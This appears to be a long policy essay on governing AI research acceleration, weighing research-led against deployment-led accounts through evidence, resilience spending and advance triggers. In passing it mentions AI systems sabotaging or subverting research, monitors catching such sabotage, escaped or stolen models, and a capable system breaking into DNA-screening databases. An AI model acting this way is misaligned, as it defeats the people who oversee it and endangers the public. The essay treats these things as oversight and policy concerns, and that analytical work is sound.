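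The slow pace of these rules is also a problem. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and its last high-risk duties will apply in 2028. Models change much faster. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by December UK AISI had tested two successors, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. A medical device built on the newest model could easily be two models behind after a 269-day review. If AI progressed ten times faster than it does now, those 269 days would cover more than seven years of progress at today's pace.

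But rules that set performance requirements stay useful longer than rules written for particular models. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Ophthalmic Devices; Classification of the Retinal Diagnostic Software Device* (2022) added the eye-test conditions to federal regulations almost four years after the original decision. The delay did little harm, because any algorithm should have to be tested for how many cases it catches. A regulator can also agree in advance which updates need no new review, as the FDA did with IDx. This seems to suit AI better than reviewing every version faster, provided the company keeps measuring errors after each update.

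### Checks outside the laboratory

Even an AI system built in secret has to act through the outside world to do most kinds of harm. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI will spread slowly, but they point out that an attacker does not have to wait for slow organisations to adopt it, so their argument does not make misuse less of a concern. An attacker still needs materials, access to someone's computers or a way to move money, and people can put checks at each of those points without knowing which AI was involved.

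Biological attacks have the most such steps. Someone who gets a dangerous design from a model must still buy materials, find specialised equipment and master laboratory skills that are hard to learn from text. Many groups order their DNA from manufacturers, which can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Kapoor and Narayanan want better screening of these orders, tracking of dangerous materials, and exercises in which trusted experts look for gaps.

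Screening DNA orders has weaknesses that grow as AI becomes more capable. A list of known pathogens may not catch a new sequence with the same effect, and IFP reports that current models can design working viral genomes. Screeners would have to predict what a sequence does as well as check what it resembles. Customers can also avoid screening by using a supplier that does not screen or by making DNA on a machine in their own laboratory. Rules that cover all suppliers and the makers of these machines are therefore much more effective than rules that cover only the most careful suppliers.

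In computer security, misuse is limited by patching, the routine work of fixing flaws and installing the fixes. Even if a model can identify a hundred flaws, an attacker can use it to exploit only those the target has not patched.

Payments are another checkpoint, because a thief or blackmailer usually needs to turn a successful attack into money. A bank can check that the name on an account matches the intended recipient, and it can hold an unusual transfer until a person confirms it by another route. These checks work whether or not the fraudster uses a cloned voice, but they are weaker when the money moves through cryptocurrency.

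Operators of power grids and water systems can defend them with physical limits and manual operation. A valve that cannot open beyond a safe point stays safe whoever controls the software, and staff who practise running a plant by hand can take over when they no longer trust what the screens show.

These checkpoints are only a partial answer to a research-led transformation. They do nothing about the research loop, which needs only chips, electricity and data. Nor would they stop a company from using a private lead to dominate markets or politics by legal means. A sufficiently capable system might also attack the checks themselves, for example by breaking into the database that screens DNA orders. Still, they help much more than a hiring rule can, because they make many harmful plans slower and easier to notice.

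### Paying for resilience

A rule can require a hospital to patch its computers, but a small hospital may have nobody to do it. Resilience spending is therefore a separate policy from regulation.

The history of computer security supports relying on public defences against misuse. Early internet worms did billions of dollars in damage, and teenagers brought down major websites. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that defenders recovered through safer browsers and operating systems, automatic testing, faster patching and bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws), rather than limits on who could own a computer. For years, free tools have found flaws far faster than people can, and defenders gained more from them than attackers did because they had better access to the systems being tested.

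That precedent is more reassuring for Google than for a rural hospital. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at risk, and that AI may upset the balance between attackers and defenders again. They see company programmes such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected defenders access to the company's strongest models, as useful but insufficient. They want public money for AI-assisted simulated attacks on these institutions, and bug bounties that extend beyond technology companies' products. The institutions will also need engineers to fix the flaws that the tests find, because otherwise they will mostly be left with a list that attackers could steal.

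This spending is useful under both accounts. If wide deployment leads the transformation, criminals will have cheap, capable models and hospitals will depend on more software. If research labs lead it, the same defences limit what an escaped or stolen model can reach. Even if AI disappoints, they will still be needed against ransomware and natural epidemics. IFP, which starts from the research-led account, also recommends investing in cybersecurity and biosecurity, though these are only two of its 23 measures.

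### Why governments underfund it

The political obstacles described earlier are part of the explanation, and so is the question of who bears the costs. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that restrictions are morally satisfying because they burden the companies that create the risk. Resilience, by contrast, is funded by taxpayers.

Successful defence is also hard to see, so politicians get little credit for the attacks it prevents. A hospital that spends on backups has less to spend on nurses this year. Much of the damage from a breach falls on patients and neighbouring hospitals, so each hospital has reason to spend less than society would want. This is an ordinary argument for public funding that applied before AI.

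### Whether defences can keep up

Resilience is hardest to maintain when AI capabilities jump suddenly. IFP describes Claude Mythos as a significant jump in cyber ability, and in IFP's most worrying scenario, jumps at least that large arrive every week or even every day. A defence that responds to each new capability would fail in that scenario. Software makers might write fixes with AI in minutes, but a hospital cannot restart its intensive care systems every day to install them.

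Even slower progress is hard for defenders to keep up with. UK AISI estimates that the length of cyber task models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, which is about a fourteenfold increase in 18 months. A hospital that begins an 18-month upgrade today would finish it facing attackers with far better tools than it planned for. Restricting the newest models would help for a while, but in October open-weight models were only six to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

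Patches and vaccines depend on knowing the attack. Defences that depend on this much less include offline backups, good ventilation, stocks of protective masks, and networks divided so that an intruder in the billing office cannot reach the scanners. These take money and years of work, but they keep much of their value when attacks change quickly. A government that takes the research-led account seriously should buy more of them, and early, because it could not build them in the middle of a fast acceleration.

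Public defences would not always be enough. Against an engineered virus, masks and ventilation would give people more time to respond but would not end the danger. If research labs lead the transformation, resilience cannot replace oversight of those labs, but it makes a failure of that oversight less catastrophic.

### Preparing for job losses

Workers need a different kind of resilience. The evidence that AI has harmed them so far is weak. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the journalist Derek Thompson's finding that American unemployment was below 5% and that employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to automation. But averages can hide trouble among people looking for a first job, and they are a poor guide to how more capable AI agents will affect work.

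Income support is a better hedge than retraining. Retraining helps if AI remains unable to do the new job for some years after the course ends, which is plausible if wide deployment leads the transformation and proceeds slowly. If it proceeds quickly, AI might be able to do the new job before the worker finishes the course. Income support helps in both cases. If research labs lead and their systems turn out to be good at little besides research, there may be few lost wages to cover, and a government will have spent little on preparing the support.

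Getting ready is mostly administrative work. In 2020 Congress added a flat $600 a week to unemployment benefits, partly because many state computer systems could not quickly calculate a share of each person's old wage. Some workers received more than they had earned, while others waited weeks for any payment. Replacing those systems would help in any recession. Funding also needs attention because American employers pay for unemployment insurance through a payroll tax, which raises less money just when more people claim benefits.

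### The cost of slowing useful tools

Slow adoption of AI can mean that patients miss screening, as with IDx-DR, an AI test for diabetic retinopathy. Fewer than two thirds of Americans with diabetes get a yearly eye examination, according to Hutton (2024), in *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy*. Yet in records covering almost five million patients with diabetes, only 0.09% had received the AI test by the end of 2023, and the rate had barely changed since 2021.

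More recent studies suggest that wider use would have helped. *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (Leong, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) found that, among 3,745 patients at Johns Hopkins, AI screening was associated with more at-risk patients reaching eye care. *AI-Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* (Atta, 2026) reports about 52% lower cost per diagnosed case, mostly because patients and their carers lost less time and money.

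The FDA authorized the test in under three months, but doctors had no dedicated billing code for it until January 2021, almost three years later, so regulation was not the main obstacle to its adoption. KFF Health News lists insurance coverage, technical problems and the difficulty of fitting AI into clinics as obstacles, alongside the regulatory process. A health ministry that wanted faster adoption would therefore have to fix payment and training as well as approval times. The case is also good evidence for the view that AI spreads slowly, at least in medicine.

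A good rule can speed adoption, because approval gives doctors a reason to trust a tool and insurers a reason to pay for it. Vague or duplicated rules slow it. European medical device makers now face two sets of requirements without most of the standards that would specify how to comply, and some will sell elsewhere first.

Both camps in the Asterisk essay agreed that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good. On the research-led account, it has the further benefit that hospitals and agencies already using AI will be quicker to defend themselves with it. A sectoral rule that kept a security tool out of a hospital for two years could therefore do harm under both accounts. Regulators should have to publish how long approvals take and how many patients go without a tool while they wait, alongside the number of injuries they prevent.

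## Evidence that would favour one account over the other

Most of the policies described so far would be far more useful under one account than under the other, so a government that adopts one should keep checking whether the evidence still supports that choice. Much of the news about AI doesn't help with this, because it would be about as likely under either account.

### How evidence changes the choice

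An observation favours the research-led account if it is more likely under that account than under the deployment-led one. The likelihood ratio is the first likelihood divided by the second. A ratio of 2 means the observation is twice as likely if research labs lead as it is if wide deployment does. Even a dramatic observation is no evidence either way if its ratio is 1.

Updating a probability means converting it to odds, multiplying by the ratio and converting back. In the worked example, a government puts p, the probability of the research-led account, at 0.4, which is odds of two thirds (0.4/0.6). Evidence with a ratio of 2 doubles the odds to four thirds and raises p to 0.57. Lab oversight was the best of the three policies whenever p was above 0.5, so the government should switch to it. Evidence with a ratio of a half cuts the odds to one third and p to 0.25, and sectoral rules become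 the best choice.

Weaker evidence would also change the decision, because monitoring is the best choice only when the ratio is between 0.9 and 1.5. A government loses little by choosing wrongly near those limits. Even at 0.57, lab oversight is worth only about 0.6 of a point more than monitoring. At 0.25, sectoral rules are worth a full point more.

The ratios of independent findings multiply, so two such findings with a ratio of 2 each would take p from 0.4 to 0.73. Ten articles about one company's announcement count as one finding.

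### Signs inside the companies

Toner's workshop listed signs that would show how far companies have automated AI research. Some are abilities that a highly automated laboratory would need, such as finishing tasks that take people months, learning new skills on the job, and handling tasks with vague goals and no clear measure of success. Others are scores on tests of research skills. Toner and colleagues rank these skills, from lowest to highest, as software engineering, running experiments, proposing experiments, and setting the direction of a whole research programme. They knew of no tests for the top two, so there may be little data on those until shortly before full automation. Until then, the best substitute is how quickly AI improves at the lower two.

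The rest of the list covers how companies divide research spending between staff and compute, whom they hire and lay off, how large a task they hand to AI, and whether researchers keep finding new kinds of work that AI cannot do. It also covers the gap between a company's internal and public models, the measured pace of research progress, and researchers' own impressions. Toner and colleagues rate the last two, along with tests of how long a task AI can complete, as valuable and easy to collect now.

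Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics, many of which track whether people can still oversee the research.

| How to collect it | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on research tasks; the same tasks done by people, by AI and by both together; how often monitors catch an AI that researchers have told to sabotage work; tests for misaligned behaviour; the yearly fall in compute needed for a given score |
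| Surveys | How much staff think AI speeds them up; how far AI takes part in major decisions |
| Work records | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI's work, by how closely people reviewed it; attempts by AI to subvert research |
| Company data | Number and seniority of researchers; how the company divides its compute; compute as a share of research spending; which actions AI may take without approval |

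Many of these figures would rise under either account, at least for a while, because a company that saw AI as an ordinary tool would still delegate more work to it. An official can learn more by looking at several figures together. For example, if a company cuts its research staff and its models still improve faster, AI is probably replacing researchers as well as helping them.

The length of time a company uses a model internally before releasing it should distinguish the two accounts fairly well. If a model's main value is in selling it, the company has a strong reason to release it quickly. If its main value is in speeding up research, the company may keep it internal for many months. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, which fits either account. Officials would also need to know why a company had delayed a release, since safety testing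 can take months too.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence about one company's pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team from METR, an evaluation group, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, ending on 29 October, and worked roughly the hours of two and a half full-time staff. The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

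The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark scale from the first section. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on this and other evidence, most of the team concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear goals, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

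The estimate depends on how METR analysed the data. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR varied its assumption about the distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most versions fitted the data about equally well. Adding models from every other developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that this drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

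A one-off jump is another possible explanation, since Mythos was much stronger than its predecessors. Mowshowitz thinks the results for public models alone could support that explanation, but not once METR adds the unreleased ones. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos also fits well if progress afterwards is 1.63 times as fast as before. So a jump may explain part of the rise, but probably not all of it.

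METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, that means it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it is much less sure about the 80% and thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers disagreed about the cause. One said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

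Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the project, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that researchers must have sped up far more than twofold. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. Compute did not grow faster, so Cotra estimates that algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as people. If the two matter equally and extra labour can partly make up for missing experiments, researchers must be working four to nine times as fast. Because ideas also get harder to find, Cotra guesses that the figure is now about ten. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said their best internal model made them about 12 times as fast.

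She takes this as a sign that the loop may soon speed up dramatically, but the same numbers fit a model in which it stalls. One such model uses Erdil and Barnett's elasticity of 0.7 and a company that spends half its research budget on compute. The company's researchers would have to work about 12 times as fast, which is what the staff reported, for its algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast. The company has already had much of the available benefit, because even unlimited researchers would only make its algorithms improve five times as fast.

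The two models make different predictions about what happens next. On Cotra's assumptions, a fivefold improvement in algorithms corresponds to an overall pace three to four times the old one. If Anthropic's pace went well beyond that without faster growth in its stock of chips, the elasticity of 0.7 would be very hard to defend.

### Anthropic's 26%

Anthropic has estimated how much of its R&D Claude leads. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company collected about 15,000 model development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's share of it on a scale proposed by Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from below 1% in February. Leading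 means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none.

The rise from 1% to 26% in six months may exaggerate the change because it depends on a threshold. If many tasks were just below the level that counts as "led by AI" in February, a modest improvement would have moved them above it. The company also used its own model as the judge, and the 26% measures the amount of work, not its importance. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

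The 26% alone is weak evidence for the research-led account, because the people who build AI know it best and would probably be among the first to hand work to it even if the effects on research were limited. It is much stronger evidence alongside METR's estimate of the pace. Suppose that a year from now AI leads 60% of the work and Anthropic is still improving its models at twice the old rate. Something AI cannot do, or a shortage of chips for experiments, would then be limiting progress. If the pace had instead risen to four times the old rate, it would be hard to argue that such limits mattered much.

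The same measurements also cover oversight. In August, Anthropic's monitoring system blocked roughly one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions its agents made. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a further check, and staff review about 50 of them. These figures provide little evidence about which account is true, but they help in judging how much the company's staff could notice if research did accelerate.

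### Epoch AI's index across all companies

Epoch AI applies its index to released models from every company. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and it found no speed-up as of August. The 11 November edition of *The Epoch Brief* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, against 169 for the previous best, GPT-6 Astra. The five-point gain equals about four months' progress at the earlier rate, and the new score was above the trend. On 17 November Epoch AI added that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2.

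The steady trend until August can be consistent with METR's finding. By dprkay's reading of the graph, Anthropic's models have been gaining about 29 points a year on the company's version of the index. Epoch AI's figure, however, tracks the leader, whichever company that is, and leaves out unreleased models. A company that is behind can therefore double its rate of improvement without changing the best score. The index would show the acceleration only after the company took the lead and released its model, which Anthropic did in November.

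Two new models that score above the trend are weak evidence of a lasting change, since one good month can be luck. If the best score keeps rising by 25 or 30 points a year through 2027, that will be much stronger evidence, and Anthropic could not have chosen the figures. But Epoch AI's index will always be late for a government worried about secret progress, because it can only include models that outsiders can use.

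### Signs in the wider economy

If wide deployment leads the transformation, the signs will appear in surveys of workers and firms, in productivity and wages, and in how AI companies use their chips. These data are easier to get than a laboratory's internal records, but they reflect changes more slowly.

Estimates of AI adoption vary widely with what a survey measures. In the 2024 figures from the first section, many American adults had tried generative AI but used it in very few of their working hours. Firms have been slower to adopt it than individuals. The Census Bureau's regular survey found that just under 10% of American firms were using AI to produce goods or services in August 2025, up from under 4% two years earlier. The share of working hours is the best of these measures, because a firm counts as a user whether one employee drafts emails with AI or AI agents run the whole accounts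 department.

Productivity responds later. Suppose people used AI in a tenth of all working hours and got 50% more done in those hours. Output per hour would rise by 5%, or one percentage point a year if the change took five years. That would be large compared with the long-run American average of 1.9% a year, but it would take several years to distinguish from business-cycle fluctuations.

Wages are harder to interpret because AI can raise the pay of people whose work it improves and lower the pay of those it replaces. The averages show little harm so far, as the previous section described. If wages and hiring fell in jobs exposed to AI relative to similar jobs that AI cannot do, that would be good evidence for the fast version of the deployment-led account, especially if it happened in many occupations at once.

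Revenue growth needs careful interpretation because the combined total can accelerate even if no company's growth does. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. If one company with 80% of the revenue grows 3.5-fold a year and another with 20% grows tenfold, the total grows 4.8-fold in the first year and 6.2-fold in the second, because the faster-growing company has become a larger part of it.

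The share of compute that serves customers may be the most informative economic figure, because a company loses money if it misallocates its chips. A company that expected to profit mainly from automating its own research would keep chips for research even while customers were waiting to buy access to them. Li and Bye's figure of 20% for compute that earns revenue is an outside assumption, and the split Anthropic published for one week in July covers only research compute.

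| Signal | Latest figure | Would favour the research-led account | Would favour the deployment-led account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of model improvement | About twice the old rate at Anthropic, October 2026 | Four times the old rate without faster growth in chips | A return to the old rate |
| AI research that AI leads | 26% at Anthropic, August 2026 | Rises, and the pace rises with it | Rises while the pace stays flat |
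| Internal use before announcement | Six weeks for Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | Many months, without a safety reason | A few weeks or less |
| Compute that serves customers | 20%, an outside assumption | Falls while customers are waiting | Rises |
| Working hours in which Americans use AI | 0.5% to 3.5%, August 2024 | Stays low while research accelerates | Climbs quickly in many occupations |
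| American productivity growth | 1.9% a year on average since 1988 | Changes only after research has accelerated | Rises for several years before research accelerates |
| Jobs and pay in exposed occupations | Unemployment below 5%, pay rising | Changes only after research has accelerated | Fall in many occupations first |

### Signals that fit both accounts

Some of the most quoted figures about AI, most clearly the amount of code it writes, barely help to choose between the accounts. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. For the third quarter, the company put code per engineer at more than 45 times the 2024 level, as Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Code per engineer therefore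 grew more than fivefold in one quarter, but METR's assessment contains no evidence that research grew as much.

Code is quick to produce and easy for a computer to check, so AI would probably write most of it under either account. If the chance of this were 95% on the research-led account and 90% on the deployment-led account, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.06. Observing it would then raise p, the probability of the research-led account, only from 0.4 to 0.41.

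The amount of code may still help to estimate how much faster researchers work. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, assumed that each line was as good as before and found that, under several standard economic models, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output at Anthropic. Others at METR disagree with his modelling. Even if he is right, his result supports only part of the research-led account, because the dispute is about what limits progress once researchers are fast.

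The same applies to self-reports. In METR's survey from May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers, possibly because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them. *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at only about 1.6 times shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos, so these figures cannot all measure the same thing.

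Saturated benchmarks fail for a different reason. They set only a lower limit on a model's ability, as did the cyberattack simulations that Claude Mythos completed for UK AISI. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in METR's test of how long a task AI can complete, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on the model's ability. The apparent acceleration in early 2026 might therefore have been real or a statistical artefact. METR lists saturation among the reasons its November estimate could be wrong, since Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming saturated.

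### Combining the two sets of signs

The accounts differ over the order of events, so evidence from laboratories and from the economy is most useful together. Erdil and Barnett expect several visible waves of job automation before any explosion in research. In late 2026 the order looks closer to the reverse, with one leading company improving its models about twice as fast while the labour market has changed little.

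That order counts against the fast version of the deployment-led account, but much less against the slow one, since Narayanan and Kapoor expect models to improve long before organisations change. Suppose the chance of seeing this pattern by now was 60% on the research-led account, 15% on the fast version and 45% on the slow version, and a government had thought the two versions equally likely. The pattern would then have a 30% chance on the deployment-led account as a whole, half its chance on the research-led account, so p would rise from 0.4 to 0.57. The slow version would also become three times as likely as the fast one, which matters to a labour ministry whatever happens to p.

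A ratio of 2 is probably too high, because it makes no allowance for the weaknesses in METR's estimate. The estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, most of the supporting evidence is private, and it covers one company. A ratio of 1.5 seems more reasonable, and it would bring p to exactly 0.5, where lab oversight and monitoring are equally good. The numbers are rough, but a government that chose monitoring in early 2026 because it doubted the research-led account now has much less reason to rank monitoring above lab oversight.

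### Why the two camps may read the same data differently

Toner and colleagues found that both camps can explain away evidence against their view. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, sceptics saw a sign of limited general intelligence, while optimists, who expected fast progress, blamed poor software tools that would soon improve. When AI takes over more research tasks, optimists expect it to help automate the rest. Sceptics reply that those tasks were unusually easy to describe and check, and that AI will therefore reach the next obstacle sooner.

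Some of the disagreement is between models that predict the same data for years. Toner and colleagues describe one in which AI automates parts of research but the remaining parts hold back the whole. In another, researchers keep finding new kinds of work that only people can do, so AI research can move very fast while still needing them. Either could look like the start of an explosion. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A sceptic can fairly answer that a bottleneck is hard to see until progress reaches it.

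The best protection is for both camps to write down, before the data arrive, how likely they think each result is. A camp that gives every result the same probability is not making a prediction. Forecasts also show who was surprised, and a finding that surprised its own investigators is harder to dismiss as wishful thinking. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

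### Evidence that companies hold back

The second obstacle is that the companies own the best evidence. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report, and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers go faster. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which would best show whether the loop is likely to continue. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

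Redaction can also change the public's impression. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and described a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

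Companies also have reasons to exaggerate. Toner and colleagues note that a company may share selected figures to attract investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published its assessment. An outside evaluator reduces this problem but does not remove it. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR also notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

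Outsiders can gather some of this evidence without companies' permission. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that non-profit groups use public sources to estimate companies' research staff and use of compute. They want governments to build systems for confidential reporting of the rest, starting with AI's role in major decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research, how compute is divided, and compute's share of research spending. If companies refuse to report, disclosure laws and whistleblower protection could reveal some of this information.

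They also suggest that companies' figures could be combined into industry-wide totals to protect commercial secrets, but totals could hide the most important case for this question. If four companies improved at their old pace and a fifth improved five times as fast, the average would be 1.8 times the old pace, which would look like a moderate speed-up across the industry. Officials trying to detect a research-led transformation would need each company's figures, even if the public saw only the total.

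## Setting triggers and standby powers in advance

The worked example assumed a government could switch policies as soon as its evidence changed. Real governments take months or years to pass a law and train inspectors, so good evidence can arrive too late to use. They can shorten the delay by making part of the decision early. A trigger is an observation, chosen in advance, that sets off a specified policy step.

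American unemployment insurance has used an automatic trigger since 1970. The Labor Department tracks the share of insured workers in each state who are claiming benefits. If that share averages at least 5% over 13 weeks, and is at least a fifth higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years, people who have used up their ordinary benefits can get up to 13 more weeks. Congress does not have to vote, and the extra weeks end when the figure drops. The rule has the five parts that any trigger needs: an indicator, a threshold, someone to confirm the reading, a step that follows and a way to reverse that step.

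Even this trigger has gone wrong. In a long slump, unemployment can stay very high without rising from the year before, so the extra benefits would have stopped while jobs were still scarce. Congress had to loosen the comparison in December 2010.

Triggers for AI are mostly less complete. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should rethink their assumptions if AI can finish software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. These indicators have thresholds, but crossing one prompts only a rethink, and no one is assigned to confirm that it has been crossed.

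Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, describe a trigger for pausing research. An independent auditor picks a piece of a developer's research, such as a change to how a model trains, and asks the staff responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, work that depends on it stops until the auditor confirms that they can. The staff may appeal. The audit avoids having to set a limit on automation. But it tests only understanding, and a team could fully understand its work while moving dangerously fast.

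### Promises, review dates and standby powers

Governments and companies can commit themselves in advance in several ways. These differ most in who judges whether the trigger has been met and in what happens if nobody acts.

| Mechanism | Who judges the condition | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Company if-then commitment | The company | Development continues |
| Law with a review date | A regulator or legislature | The old rule stays |
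| Law with an expiry date | The legislature | The rule disappears |
| Standby power | An official or panel named in the law | The power stays unused |

Company commitments have the longest record. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett proposed in *Coordinated Pausing* that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause together when a model failed. The same year, Anthropic promised to pause scaling if its safety procedures could not keep up. Meta and OpenAI made similar promises in 2025. In August 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders quoted all three promises in a letter to the companies and demanded that they pause. Mowshowitz reproduces the letter in *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

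Anthropic had already dropped its unilateral commitment in February 2026. OpenAI did invoke its "critical" threshold, for the model Astra. It locked the model down and took extra precautions, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, still meant to release it soon, according to Mowshowitz. Altman also said the July break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Companies do sometimes pause, but they decide for themselves when to resume.

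None of these promises depends on how much research AI is doing. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on that, but Bodkin and colleagues found in October 2026 that neither had proposed a level at which the figures would trigger limits.

Competition explains much of the weakness. Each company might prefer that everyone slow down, but a company that slows down alone loses customers and staff. This is the prisoner's dilemma in Axios's headline. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's proposals let a company lower its safeguards if a rival passes the same capability threshold without them. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving disputes the prisoner's dilemma analogy in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. He thinks the danger is now great enough that a company would gain by stopping alone, and that doing so would make it easier for others to stop too.

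Mengesha proposes making promises harder to break. A public authority would keep a registry where AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies filed plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. Some might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act. The bond would have to be very large, since Anthropic spent roughly $100 million a day on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

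Laws last longer than promises, but their thresholds can become outdated. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) points out that within months DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind its leading reasoning system. Changing the figure would have taken a new bill. Winter and Bullock prefer to let an agency update such definitions. The EU AI Act does this in part, but it fixes the model, not the company, as the thing to regulate, and it is often unclear when a modified model counts as a new one.

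A review date does not guarantee that legislators will revise a law, and a law with an expiry date can lapse because they fail to agree on renewing it. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. If a law on AI companies' internal research came up for renewal in a year like that, it could lapse just when officials needed it.

More broadly, Winter and Bullock propose avoiding heavy regulation now while building the ability to regulate well later. They favour reporting rules, whistleblower protection, model testing, better security and much more hiring, perhaps including a reserve corps of private experts the government could call on in an emergency. They also support rules that take effect only when a stated condition arises. Taxpayers would bear most of the costs, and Winter and Bullock would accept almost any amount, even if a given measure had a 95% chance of being wasted.

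The argument about delay is strong, but the one about money is weaker because it would justify nearly any programme with a small chance of helping. Good engineers are also scarcer than money. Winter and Bullock deliberately leave wider emergency authority out of their standby powers. They cite a dispute in which, on their account, the Department of War used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish Anthropic over a contract negotiation.

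Meanwhile, the American government has improvised. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. With a standby law, companies would at least know in advance what triggers such restrictions and how they end.

### Warning time and preparation time

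A trigger is useful only if the warning it gives is longer than the time needed to prepare. Suppose a trigger gives 12 months' warning before AI research speeds up dangerously. Passing an oversight law takes eight months, then writing the rules takes four, then hiring and training inspectors takes six. Oversight would start after 18 months, six months too late.

If the law already exists and the inspectors are trained, officials need one month to confirm the reading, two to finish the rules and three to settle staff inside the companies. They are ready in six months, with six to spare.

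| Illustrative case | Warning (months) | Preparation (months) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab oversight from scratch | 12 | 18 | 6 months late |
| Lab oversight with a standby law and trained staff | 12 | 6 | 6 months to spare |
| The same, if AI progress doubles in pace | 6 | 6 | Nothing to spare |
| Sectoral rule from scratch, slow adoption | 48 | 55 | 7 months late |
| Sectoral rule with standards already written, slow adoption | 48 | 18 | 30 months to spare |
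| The same, with fast adoption | 12 | 18 | 6 months late |

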